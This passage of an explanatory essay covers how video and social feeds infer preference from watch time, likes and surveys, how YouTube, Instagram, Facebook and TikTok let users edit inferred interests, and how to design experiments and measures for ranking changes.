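#### A baseline for length, habit and session

For each action, the model first makes a baseline prediction from the length of the video, the user's general habits and the current session. The baseline has no information about whether this video suits this user. The factors then raise or lower the prediction:

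score for an action = baseline for that action + adjustment from the factors

In symbols, with k standing for the action:

ℓₖ = bₖ(x_b) + γₖ · hₖ(mₖ ⊙ z)

Here x_b is the information about length, habit and session, and bₖ is the baseline. The three factors are z, and mₖ selects which of them can be used in this prediction. The function hₖ turns the selected factors into an adjustment, which the positive number γₖ scales. For a yes-or-no action, ℓₖ is the logarithm of the odds, which the model converts into a probability.

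Suppose one user likes 5% of all videos and another likes 0.5%, and the factors add 1.5 to the score for a like in both cases. That multiplies each user's odds by about 4.5, so the predicted chance of a like rises to 19% for the first user and 2.2% for the second. The model treats the two cases as equally strong evidence because each user is much more likely than usual to press the button, whereas a ranking by the chance of a like would treat the first as much stronger.

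The baseline trains separately on the same actions, and the rest of the model can't change it. If the two parts trained together, the factors could learn some of the effect of length, and the final score might favour long or short videos again. Even with separate training, the factors can in principle pick up length, because the model estimates them from all the available information and training only encourages them to explain what the baseline can't. The approach seems to have worked on YouTube Shorts, where predicted watch time rose with length while the consumption part of the score stayed roughly flat.

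#### Which factors each prediction can use

If a model could use three unlabelled numbers in any way that made good predictions, each number might mix consumption and valence, and nobody could tell which one to rank by. Chang and colleagues prevent this by making predictions about watching depend only on the consumption factor, and predictions of explicit feedback depend on active response and valence together.

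People have to bother to press a button to leave a like or a dislike, so active response can help predict both. The model has to use valence to predict which button a person will press. Favourable and unfavourable feedback also set the direction of the valence factor, so that a high value means a good reaction. The model doesn't count missing feedback as negative, so someone who never received a survey doesn't appear dissatisfied.

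The researchers trained the model from scratch three times to check whether the factors kept their meanings. Each time, videos that people liked and videos that received explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the valence factor. The gap was smaller on active response, and the two groups scored about the same on consumption.

The gap in valence is partly a result of the design, since the model learned valence from likes and negative feedback. The result for consumption is more informative. Once the model had accounted for length, habit and session, its prediction of how much people would watch was almost no help in predicting whether those who reacted would like or dislike the video. This agrees with De Toni and colleagues' finding on flagged videos on Kuaishou.

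#### The final score

The ranking score uses consumption and valence but leaves out active response. Chang and colleagues reason that a tendency to react is not evidence of preference unless we know whether the reaction is positive or negative. This avoids a mistake in X's formula, which rewards a predicted reply whether it is friendly or angry.

Before using the two factors, the model converts them into positive numbers:

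- Valence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−valence)), which lies between 0 and 1.
- Consumption becomes ln(1 + e^consumption), which is always positive and has no upper limit.

The researchers do not explain how they combine the two numbers into one score, and the choice could matter a lot. The table uses invented factor values to show how the three videos would score if YouTube added the two numbers or multiplied them.

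| Video | Consumption | Valence | Consumption, converted | Valence, converted | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash clip | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 0.46 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| Joke | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1.94 | 0.82 |

Adding the numbers leaves the crash clip narrowly first, even though the model correctly predicts that the user will dislike it. Multiplying them puts it last, because a low valence reduces the value of all the expected viewing. Weighting the two terms could change either result. So a company can build a model that detects valence and still recommend crash clips if its final formula gives consumption too much influence.

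### Results on YouTube Shorts

The researchers compared the new model's predictions with those of the model YouTube was already using. For watch time, the table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that penalises large mistakes more heavily. For the other signals, it gives PR-AUC, which is higher when the views the model ranks as most likely to produce an action do produce it. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC about equal to the share of views in which the action occurs.

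| Signal | Better if | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | Lower | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Completion | Higher | 0.6898 | 0.6722 |
| Like | Higher | 0.2522 | 0.3190 |
| Dislike | Higher | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |

The new model predicted likes and dislikes considerably better but was worse at predicting who would finish a video. Its completion score averaged 0.0032 higher than the old model's for videos longer than 60 seconds and 0.0053 lower for shorter ones. Both differences are much smaller than the overall loss of 0.0176, so much of that loss may come from comparisons between short and long videos, where a model can do well just by predicting that people finish short ones.

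Chang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the new model measures preference better. That is reasonable, but part of the pattern may arise because the new model has to compress everything about a view into three numbers, which may lose information that helps predict whether people will finish short videos.

The model's two parts also depend on each other to very different degrees.

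| Signal | Baseline alone | Factors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.3065 | 0.6617 | 0.6722 |
| Skip | 0.1840 | 0.5016 | 0.5100 |
| Like | 0.1860 | 0.0715 | 0.3190 |
| Dislike | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0054 |

The factors alone predict completions and skips almost as well as the whole model. They predict likes badly until the baseline is added, probably because people differ so much in how readily they press the button. This supports accounting for habit before interpreting a like.

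Dislikes remain very hard to predict. A score of 0.0054 is 42% better than the old model's, but it means that only roughly one in 185 of the views the model flags as likely dislikes ends in a dislike. Valence also draws on likes and survey answers, so it may be more reliable than this figure suggests. Even so, the model probably has much better evidence about what people enjoy than about what they would rather not have seen.

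YouTube then ran a 14-day A/B test in which the new model replaced the one used at an early scoring stage. Its main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%, and its measures of unwanted side effects did not change noticeably. New videos also became more than 2% better at attracting early engagement.

The 2.67% rise in enjoyment is large compared with the changes in most of the other live tests, but Chang and colleagues do not say how they measured enjoyment. If they used surveys, the rise is good evidence that people were happier with what they saw. If they counted likes or long views, it may partly reflect the signals the model learned to predict. The test also replaced the whole model at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from valence and how much from correcting for length and habit.

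### Viewers who never react

The model helps the horrified viewer more than any correction for length, because it can lower the crash clip's score even if that viewer never presses a button. If a few other viewers disliked similar clips or rated them poorly in surveys, the model can learn that such clips tend to have a negative valence and apply this to everyone who resembles those viewers.

As with surveys, this works only if people who react have similar opinions to people who don't. The baseline accounts for how often each person reacts, but not for the opinions of viewers who don't react. If crash enthusiasts like the clips while horrified viewers move on, most of the recorded reactions will be favourable, and the model will predict that people enjoy them. This could easily happen because dislikes are rare.

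Consumption also remains in the score, and it has the most influence when the model has little evidence about valence. In the table above, multiplying the two numbers put the crash last because its valence was −1. If the model had no evidence either way and estimated its valence as 0, the crash's product would rise from 0.46 to 0.85, ahead of the joke at 0.82.

YouTube could remove consumption from the score entirely, but it would then have to rank most videos by a valence estimate based on the small minority of views that produce a reaction. It would also lose evidence, since people tend to watch things they like for longer. A more cautious option would be to limit how much consumption can raise a video's score until the model has enough reactions or survey answers to estimate the video's valence. Crash clips would then need some sign of approval to reach the top of the feed, but guitar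 lessons whose viewers rarely react would need one too.

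## Letting people correct what the system has inferred

A platform that can't tell whether someone welcomed a crash clip can show them the interests it has inferred and let them correct the list. A viewer who was horrified by the clip might find "car crashes" between guitar and comedy, and remove it. This identifies what they objected to more clearly than pressing "not interested" on one clip, and it should affect every later clip. They can also do it days afterwards, when the clip is no longer on screen.

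Most large platforms now offer some way for people to correct what the system has inferred about them. Some let people raise or lower topics on a list, some let them reset their recommendations, and some accept instructions in their own words. The system may treat any of these as binding or only weigh it against the person's behaviour.

### What the platforms offer in late 2026

Facebook's "Your Algorithm" shows people the interests that the system has inferred from their activity. They can add or remove topics, and since October 2026 they can also do so by typing into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Meta said that recommendations can change within the same session, but also that it combines people's instructions with its existing signals, according to Christoph Trattner's opinion piece *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026).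 A topic that someone adds gets extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

Instagram launched its version for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. Tapping a topic shows examples of the videos it covers, according to Social Media Today. This helps because "cars" could mean repairs, racing or crashes. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days.

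| Control | What people can ask for | Is the request binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to add or remove, or a request in their own words | No, Facebook combines it with other signals |
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | It binds the list of interests, but the feed only partly follows the list |
| Threads | More or less of a topic for up to a week | No, Threads weighs it for the chosen period |
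| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Topics to see more or less of | No, TikTok says a lowered topic will not disappear entirely |

Platforms make firmer promises about things that are easy to identify, such as a post's author, than about subjects, which the system will sometimes fail to recognise. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, if someone presses "Not Interested" on a recommended Instagram post, the system stops showing them posts from that author and "will attempt to demote similar content". Instagram also lets people hide recommendations that contain chosen words, but hiding "crash" would remove posts about a stock market crash and miss a crash video with no caption.

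A reset is more drastic. Instagram's keeps the accounts someone follows, then personalises recommendations again from what they do next. This suits someone who wants a fresh start, but it does little for the horrified viewer, because their next 20-second stare at a crash can lead the system to infer again that they like such content.

### How Instagram writes a list of interests

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of such a control. In it, Meta engineers describe the system behind Instagram's list. Parts of that system also run on Facebook. A language model reads a summary of a person's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words. The system then looks for evidence of each proposed interest in that person's history, a step the researchers call grounding.

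Grounding searches the history in two ways. One looks for items whose content matches the phrase. The other looks for items near the phrase's position on a map that places videos close together if the same people tend to engage with them. The system pools the results and drops any interest with fewer than three supporting items.

Guo and colleagues tested different minimums by comparing the interests that met each minimum with a reference profile for the same person. Precision is the share of those interests that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's interests that met the minimum.

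| Supporting items required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

The chosen rule makes the list somewhat more accurate and much less complete. A language model wrote the reference profiles, so the table measures agreement between two automated descriptions, not agreement with users.

In a separate test of the links between interests and individual items, a language model judged 77.2% of the links relevant, and 54.4% of the items in people's histories matched at least one interest. The remaining items, nearly half, had no readable interest attached. The ranking model can still learn from them, but people can't correct what it learns by editing the list.

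When 393 users reviewed 7,261 interests displayed in the lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Their reasons for rejecting the others are some of the most direct evidence that platforms mistake attention for preference.

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| They had viewed such content without being interested | 41% |
| The interest was temporary | 29% |
| They had no interest in it | 21% |
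| Other | About 9% |

If people rejected every interest they didn't call accurate, about 4.7% of all displayed interests came from content they had viewed without being interested in it. At about 18 ratings per person, that is a little under one such mistake each. Requiring three supporting items can't prevent these mistakes, because three items show only that the person engaged with the content. In the first worked example, the feed showed three more crash clips after one long look at a crash, which could well be enough for crashes to appear on the list.

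Google found similar problems with its own profiles. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the interest behind groups of videos people had watched, then surveyed thousands of users in the United States. More than 80% said the name described the videos very or extremely closely, while 71% said they were strongly interested in seeing more. So at least 9% thought the name fit but didn't strongly want more of the subject. The main complaints were that the profiles missed important interests, inferred interests from sporadic activity, listed outdated ones or repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues don't say how common each complaint was.

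### What happens after an edit

In CLEAR, a person's edit to add or remove a topic overrides anything the system infers later, until that person changes it. The system stores these edits separately from the language model's output, so a later update can't restore "car crashes" to the list after someone has removed it.

Adding a topic also changes the feed quickly. Among people who went on to view more than ten videos that day, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. To do this, the system searches for videos on the new topic, raises their ranking scores for a while, and reserves a few top positions for them. Guo and colleagues removed these steps one after another in a randomised experiment. Removing the score boosts reduced same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved positions reduced it by another 11.1, and removing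 the special search by another 13.7. A different order of removal might have split the 33.5-point total differently. The experiment still shows that a topic list needs to affect which videos the system retrieves, because a ranking formula can't promote videos that haven't been retrieved.

Removing a topic works less completely. Instagram already filtered out groups of videos related to topics people had suppressed, and Guo and colleagues tested an additional step that demoted similar videos among ordinary recommendations. With that step, 11.8% fewer suppressed interests reappeared on the same day, and 24.0% fewer after 28 days. These are relative reductions. If 40 in 100 suppressed interests had reappeared on the first day under the old filter (an invented figure), about 35 would still have reappeared under the new one. The researchers don't give the actual rate, so a viewer horrified by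 a topic can't know how likely it is to return after they suppress it.

So a system can follow an instruction fully in one part and only partly in another. Instagram keeps a record that someone removed crashes from the list, but some crash clips still get through because the system doesn't identify them as crashes.

### More approval and less viewing time

Guo and colleagues also compared how viewers responded to recommended short videos that matched an interest they had stated and to those that didn't. All the viewers had stated at least one interest.

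| Measure | Videos matching a stated interest | Other recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on feed controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | – |
| Dwell time per impression | 10% lower | – |

About 13% of the control taps on matching videos were negative, compared with about 25% on other videos. A team would conclude that stated interests had made the feed worse if it looked at dwell time, but better if it looked at likes and taps.

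This comparison is only descriptive. Videos were not randomly assigned to match or not match an interest, so the two groups may differ in length, quality or subject. Some matching videos also had reserved places near the top of the feed, where the ordinary ranking would not have put them, which could explain some of the extra skips. People who have just asked for painting videos may be more likely than usual to press a positive button when they see one. Some may have asked for painting because they liked the idea of it, then found they preferred other videos, although the higher like rate is evidence against this as the main explanation.

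The choice of comparison also matters. Matching videos received 26% more dwell time than videos people opened from Instagram's search results, and 1.9 times the like rate. People may have spent less time on the videos from search only because they had found what they wanted.

The table shows what we would expect if ordinary recommendations contain more videos that hold people's attention without pleasing them. Establishing that this is the reason would require a randomised comparison.

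### Steering by swiping

Many people already try to correct their feeds without any list. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu, between December 2022 and April 2023. Twenty of them deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them to influence what they were shown next, almost as many as the 21 who used "Not interested". Nineteen ran searches for the same purpose, and four deliberately lingered on posts. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, because users are deliberately sending a message through ordinary behaviour that the platform records.

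People had sensible reasons for choosing between swiping and the buttons. One participant avoided "Not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. Others found swiping faster, or saved the button for things they detested. Participants used behaviour rather than buttons in 24 of the 29 instances where they described trying to make their feeds more varied. They used buttons in 10 of the 12 instances that concerned inappropriate content.

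Dwell time means something different when people use it to steer the algorithm. One man deliberately spent more time on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on videos about badminton, which he already followed. His viewing time was good evidence of what he wanted to see next, probably better than if he had watched without thinking about the algorithm, but poor evidence of which sport he liked more. Similarly, someone may skip a guitar lesson because they have seen six that day and want a change, and a system that treats the skip as dislike may remove lessons altogether.

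As people learn that platforms track viewing time, they may more often choose deliberately how long to look at something. Long viewing times would then be more informative on average, but a model trained on last year's viewers could be wrong about this year's.

Steering in this way doesn't help a horrified viewer who can't look away from the crash. The effect of even one long look can be hard to undo. One interview participant found that finishing a single long video affected her feed so strongly that she had to mark several related posts as "Not interested".

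These are reports from a small group, mostly aged 18 to 25, about what they believed their actions did. Some of those beliefs may be wrong. For example, one participant talked loudly about subjects they wanted to see, hoping the phone was listening.

### When someone watches what they asked not to see

Suppose someone asks for fewer disaster videos and a week later watches one for 40 seconds. The platform has to decide whether that view changes anything.

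A system that treats a request to see less of a subject as just one signal to weigh will still count later views against it. If the request lowers the score of disaster videos by 1 point and each long look raises it by 0.2 (both numbers are invented), five long looks cancel the request. The people who most need the request to work are those who can't look away from these videos, and it fails soonest for them. In the 2026 test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, a rejected subject came back in a third of runs once the account started watching it again.

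A binding request still holds when the person lapses, but it can also stay in force after they stop wanting it. Trattner gives the example of someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results, and then has no further use for the subject. Someone else might block news about illness during those two weeks and forget to unblock it. An outdated block is harder to notice than an outdated request for more of something, because the request puts unwanted videos in the feed. A platform that offers lasting blocks should therefore keep them visible on the list, and perhaps ask every few months whether they still apply.

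Threads avoids out-of-date requests by making each request expire within a week. In 2022, Facebook took a similar approach with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which changed ranking scores only temporarily, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). An expiry date works well for someone who wants to avoid a football result until they have watched the match, but someone who never wants to see a crash would have to repeat the request every week.

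Much of the difficulty comes from treating different requests as one. Trattner distinguishes between reducing how often a topic appears, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He proposes that a pause or an exclusion should hold for its stated time unless the person deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour. This seems right, and it helps with the disaster example. Someone who asked for fewer disaster videos still allowed for some, so watching one doesn't give the system a reason to drop the request. If they had asked for none, the platform was wrong to show the video, and the 40 seconds mostly reflect that mistake.

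But a search is stronger evidence than some other later behaviour, because a person who types "earthquake" into the search box has acted on purpose. They may still want information about only one earthquake, and several people in the interviews by Li and colleagues complained that a single search had flooded their feeds. The platform could answer the search in full and leave the recommendations alone. If searches and long views keep contradicting the instruction, the platform could interrupt the person once to ask whether they still want it, instead of guessing.

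A request may also concern something narrower than a topic. Trattner's example is a reader who wants to keep following a local newspaper but receive fewer unsolicited disaster videos. Removing "disasters" from a list of topics might hide the newspaper's flood warnings. People can express this difference more easily in plain language than through a menu, provided the platform shows how it interpreted their words and lets them correct the interpretation.

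### What European law requires

Trattner summarises two binding rules on this subject in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to choose and change the order directly. Article 38 applies only to the very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using data about a person to infer their interests.

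Article 27 gives the horrified viewer an explanation, and Article 38 lets them switch off personalisation on the largest platforms. Neither article requires a platform to offer a topic list or a full reset, or to honour a request such as "no crashes". Switching off personalisation stops their viewing time from shaping the feed, but they lose the guitar lessons along with the crashes. Three of Li and colleagues' interviewees had tried this on Xiaohongshu, outside the EU's rules, and all three turned personalisation back on because the feed became much less relevant.

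The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, but platforms don't have to follow them. The guidelines advise platforms to prioritise what children explicitly say they want over signals from their behaviour. A platform that let a few long looks cancel a child's request would go against this advice. The guidelines also recommend that children be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The Commission takes the guidelines into account when it assesses whether a platform has met its binding duty to protect minors.

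Adults have no equivalent. The Commission is preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation. Trattner argues that the Act should ensure that explicit pauses and removals last.

### People who never open the settings

The obvious objection to all these controls is that few people use them, though good figures are scarce. Guo and colleagues report that among eligible users with stated interests, 82.6% got at least 5% of their recommendations from those interests, but they don't say what share of Instagram's users that is. Meta (2022) acknowledged that when Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less", they gave its engineers far fewer examples to learn from than likes do. Only three of the 34 people in the Chinese interviews had chosen topics of interest, and participants either hadn't noticed that they could edit the choice later or saw no need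 to.

It matters less if people rarely use a topic list than if they rarely use a button on each post, because one edit to the list can affect thousands of later recommendations. Typing a sentence is also easier than finding the right menu, and in theory even a small reduction in effort makes steering a feed worthwhile for more people. But people have to suspect that the system has inferred their interests wrongly before they look for the list, and someone who thinks everyone gets as many crash clips as they do has no reason to suspect that.

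The edits could still help people who never make any. If many users remove "car crashes" and explain that they watched without interest, the company has evidence that time spent watching crashes is a poor guide to preference and can give it less weight for everyone. Users would probably remove "guitar lessons" less often, so viewing time could keep more of its weight for those videos. The company would have to adjust for differences between users who edit their lists and those who don't, as it does for people who answer surveys. It might also have to accept less viewing time if the new weights worked, since dwell time was 10% lower on videos that matched stated interests.

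## Testing whether a change helped

Instagram videos that matched people's stated interests got more likes but 10% less viewing time than other recommendations. A team that saw the same pattern after changing its own feed couldn't use viewing time to decide whether to keep the change, because the purpose of the change was to stop relying on viewing time.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new feed while the rest keep the old one, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the change. Deciding which outcomes to compare between the two groups is harder.

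### Choosing the measure

When a model is trained on answers to a survey question, better answers to that question mainly show that the training worked. Improvement on measures the model wasn't trained on is stronger evidence that a change helped. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Facebook used small negative actions, such as pressing the X on a post, to improve a model that predicted dislikes. When Facebook used this model in ranking, answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

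Broad questions are less useful because ranking changes rarely affect the answers enough to measure. The same paper describes an Instagram study in which hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. A team that wants to show fewer crash clips could ask people whether, in the past week, they had seen upsetting videos they didn't want to see.

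Both groups should receive surveys at random, including after videos they skipped. Kuaishou's rule of asking only after seven seconds or half the video could mislead a test. Suppose 400 of 1,000 views of the old feed last long enough to trigger the survey, and 240 of those viewers are satisfied. With the new feed, some lukewarm viewers leave sooner, so only 300 views qualify and 210 of those viewers are satisfied. The satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 70%, although fewer people are satisfied. (This assumes that everyone who answers is honest and nobody who left early was satisfied.)

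A change can also alter people's standards. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described in an interview what they wanted to see, then rated posts from the resulting feed and a baseline feed. They approved of 56% of posts in the interview-based feed, compared with 50% in the baseline, and disapproved of 22%, compared with 28%. But the interview seems to have made them stricter. The researchers used ratings of the baseline posts to help check for this. A company testing a topic list could similarly ask both groups to rate the same small set of posts.

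### How many views the test needs

For a yes-or-no question, this formula gives the approximate number of answers needed in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current satisfaction rate and d is the smallest change the team wants to detect. The 16 is based on the usual error rates, which are a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real difference of size d. These rates correspond to the positions 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which rounds up to 16.

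Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% requires 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01², or 38,400, answers in each group. At the survey and response rates that Li and colleagues report for Kuaishou, at most one view in 10,000 yields an answer, so each group needs at least 384 million views.

| Change to detect | Answers per group | Views per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 384 | 3.84 million |
| 60% to 65% | 1,536 | 15.4 million |
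| 60% to 61% | 38,400 | 384 million |
| 60% to 60.5% | 153,600 | 1.54 billion |

A platform with 100 million views a day and 5% of views in each group would need 77 days to detect the one-point rise. Showing surveys on 2% of views instead of Kuaishou's 0.5% would cut this to about 19 days if people kept answering at the same rate, but it would interrupt viewing more often.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, which they aren't if the same people answer repeatedly. If everyone who responded gave three answers, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two from the same person, the team would need 60% more answers, or about 61,000 per group. Weighting the answers to correct for who responds also increases the number needed. By a standard approximation, the 280 weighted answers in the earlier invented survey about crash clips are only as informative as 122 unweighted ones.

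### People hidden by the average

A small average change can be a large change for a few people. Suppose satisfaction rises by one point overall because it rises by ten points among a tenth of users and stays the same for everyone else. If that tenth also starts at 60%, the team needs 384 answers per group from them. If they account for a tenth of views, collecting those answers takes about 38 million views per group, instead of the 384 million needed to detect the overall change.

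The team has to choose such groups before the test, using earlier data. If it looked at 20 groups afterwards, it would expect one to show a significant difference by chance even if the change did nothing.

People with eating disorders are an obvious group to report separately, and people interested in body positivity may be another. Solheim and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* that in their earlier field experiment, algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity.

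### How long to run it

Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and some also compare users with a group that goes without new features for 6 to 12 months. The workshop paper gives two examples of effects that reversed over time. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

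In both cases, a short test would have misled even a company that cared only about activity. A team whose remedy reduces viewing time should therefore not assume the loss is permanent.

### Reading the results

If a fix for crash clips works, ratings should rise and the share of unwanted items should fall. Dwell time may also fall. The table applies to tests large enough to detect the changes that matter.

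| Ratings | Complaints per 1,000 impressions | Dwell time | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Down | The remedy worked, and much of the lost time was probably unwanted |
| Up | Down | Up | The remedy worked, and people found more that they liked |
| No change | Down | Down | Ambiguous, because the feed may have lost good items along with bad ones |
| Up | Up | Up | Ambiguous, because most people may be happier and a minority worse off |
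| No change | No change | Up | Ambiguous, because the feed may be more useful or just harder to leave |

Complaints should be measured per post seen, because people who see 10% fewer posts will probably complain less even if the feed is no better. The last row shows the ambiguity that Kleinberg and colleagues describe in their model.

A large independent experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary rankings or one of five new ones, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties.

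| Outcome | Average effect of the new rankings |
|---|---|
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' reported experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

Users spent more time on X with the new rankings but reported slightly worse experiences overall, so a test that measured only time would have counted the rankings as a success. The decline came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. These results are averages, so the people who spent longer on X may not be the ones who had worse experiences. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and all the effects were small. Still, time and users' own reports can move in opposite directions.

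### Whether people who come back are better off

Many companies prefer to judge a change by retention, or whether people keep coming back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) explains that sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. Retention is also better evidence of preference than dwell time in one respect, because opening an app is more of a choice than failing to look away from a video that is already playing.

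However, people can also return out of habit or because they can't stop themselves, which may be why "worth your time" answers did not help Bakhshi and colleagues predict next-day returns.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment that separated habit from lack of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, so using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less.

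To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set optional daily time limits that took effect the next day. 89% set one, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they wanted to use their apps less.

From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and took place before short-video feeds spread to most platforms, so these numbers may not apply to today's feeds. It also measured minutes rather than return visits. People can use an app more than they would like and still benefit from it overall.

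This complicates the advice to run longer tests. A longer test reveals effects that take time to appear, but it also gives habits time to form, so a feed that is merely hard to leave may score well on retention for months. A company could adapt the experiment by offering randomly chosen users of the old and new feeds an easy way to limit their future use. If the new feed brings people back more often but also leads them to set tighter limits, they probably don't want the extra visits. This test would miss people who don't recognise the problem, and Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated their future use.

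### Testing feeds that follow people's ideals

In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the people who felt better off with "ideal" articles were also willing to pay more for the service, $2.19 a month compared with $1.84 for the "actual" version, and were more likely to think the company had their interests at heart.

Data from the people whose answers trained the models suggest that following people's ideals would mean recommending articles they actually wanted to read only slightly less. When the two models would have recommended different articles, the "ideal" article scored 14.8 points higher out of 100 on how much people ideally wanted to read it, and 4.4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to.

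The researchers expected the "actual" articles to make people more likely to read similar ones in future, but found no clear difference overall. Among people who had turned down the recommended article but had to read it anyway, those given an "ideal" article were more interested in similar ones. This may mean that people sometimes avoid things they would be glad to have read, though the evidence that the two groups differed was borderline.

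To show whether people would keep using a feed that follows their ideals, an experiment would have to run that feed for months. Neither this experiment nor the re-ranking by Milli and colleagues did so. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a closer test, developed with Meta employees, in which Facebook's ranking would respond to consenting users' feedback over several months. Stray and Hadfield announced the experiment but gave no results.

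*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that stated preferences can't simply replace behavioural data, because people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why. This is a reason to ask people to judge particular videos rather than explain their tastes.

### When the survey becomes the target

A survey score can become less reliable once a company tries to maximise it. One reason is that the feed ranks videos by predicted answers, and the highest predictions include many of the model's mistakes. If the correlation between predicted and actual answers is about 0.2, as on one platform, and the relationship is linear, videos predicted to score two standard deviations above average would actually score only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The team therefore has to judge the change by new answers from randomly chosen users, not by the model's predictions.

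Creators could also ask viewers to answer "satisfied", as they already ask for likes. This is harder when surveys go to random viewers, because creators can't choose who receives one. The workshop paper gives no evidence that people game surveys, but for buttons it cites a 2019 study in which people on Twitter used reports and similar controls to benefit themselves or a cause. According to the paper, some platforms limit how much such signals count.

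There is also some evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers can improve outcomes the survey doesn't measure. In 2020 Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question. Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, although the question didn't mention misinformation.

The company may be the most likely to game a survey, since it controls the wording and timing. A team could guard against this by keeping some questions out of the training data and changing them regularly, because a feed would be harder to tune to a rotating set of questions than to a single one. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news platform for researchers that sends its users a short weekly survey covering different topics over a five-week cycle.

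### Who chooses the measures

Most results from live feeds come from the companies that run them. These companies choose what to measure, what to call it and which experiments to publish. YouTube, for example, does not explain what it means by "enjoyment".

In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that outside researchers still run few experiments on video recommenders, and they present a free platform they built for running them. In their test, 30 students watched short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The median watch time per session rose from 700 to 1,079 seconds when the recommendations beside each video were on the same subject instead of a mixture. Kim and Lee reported only behaviour, so the test can't show whether the students were glad to have watched for about six minutes longer.

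Outsiders can also test real feeds without a company's permission, as Stray and colleagues did with their browser extension. They registered their measures in advance, as did Khambatta and colleagues, so it was harder for either team to pick the most flattering result afterwards. A company could do the same by publishing its survey question, sample size and end date before a test begins.
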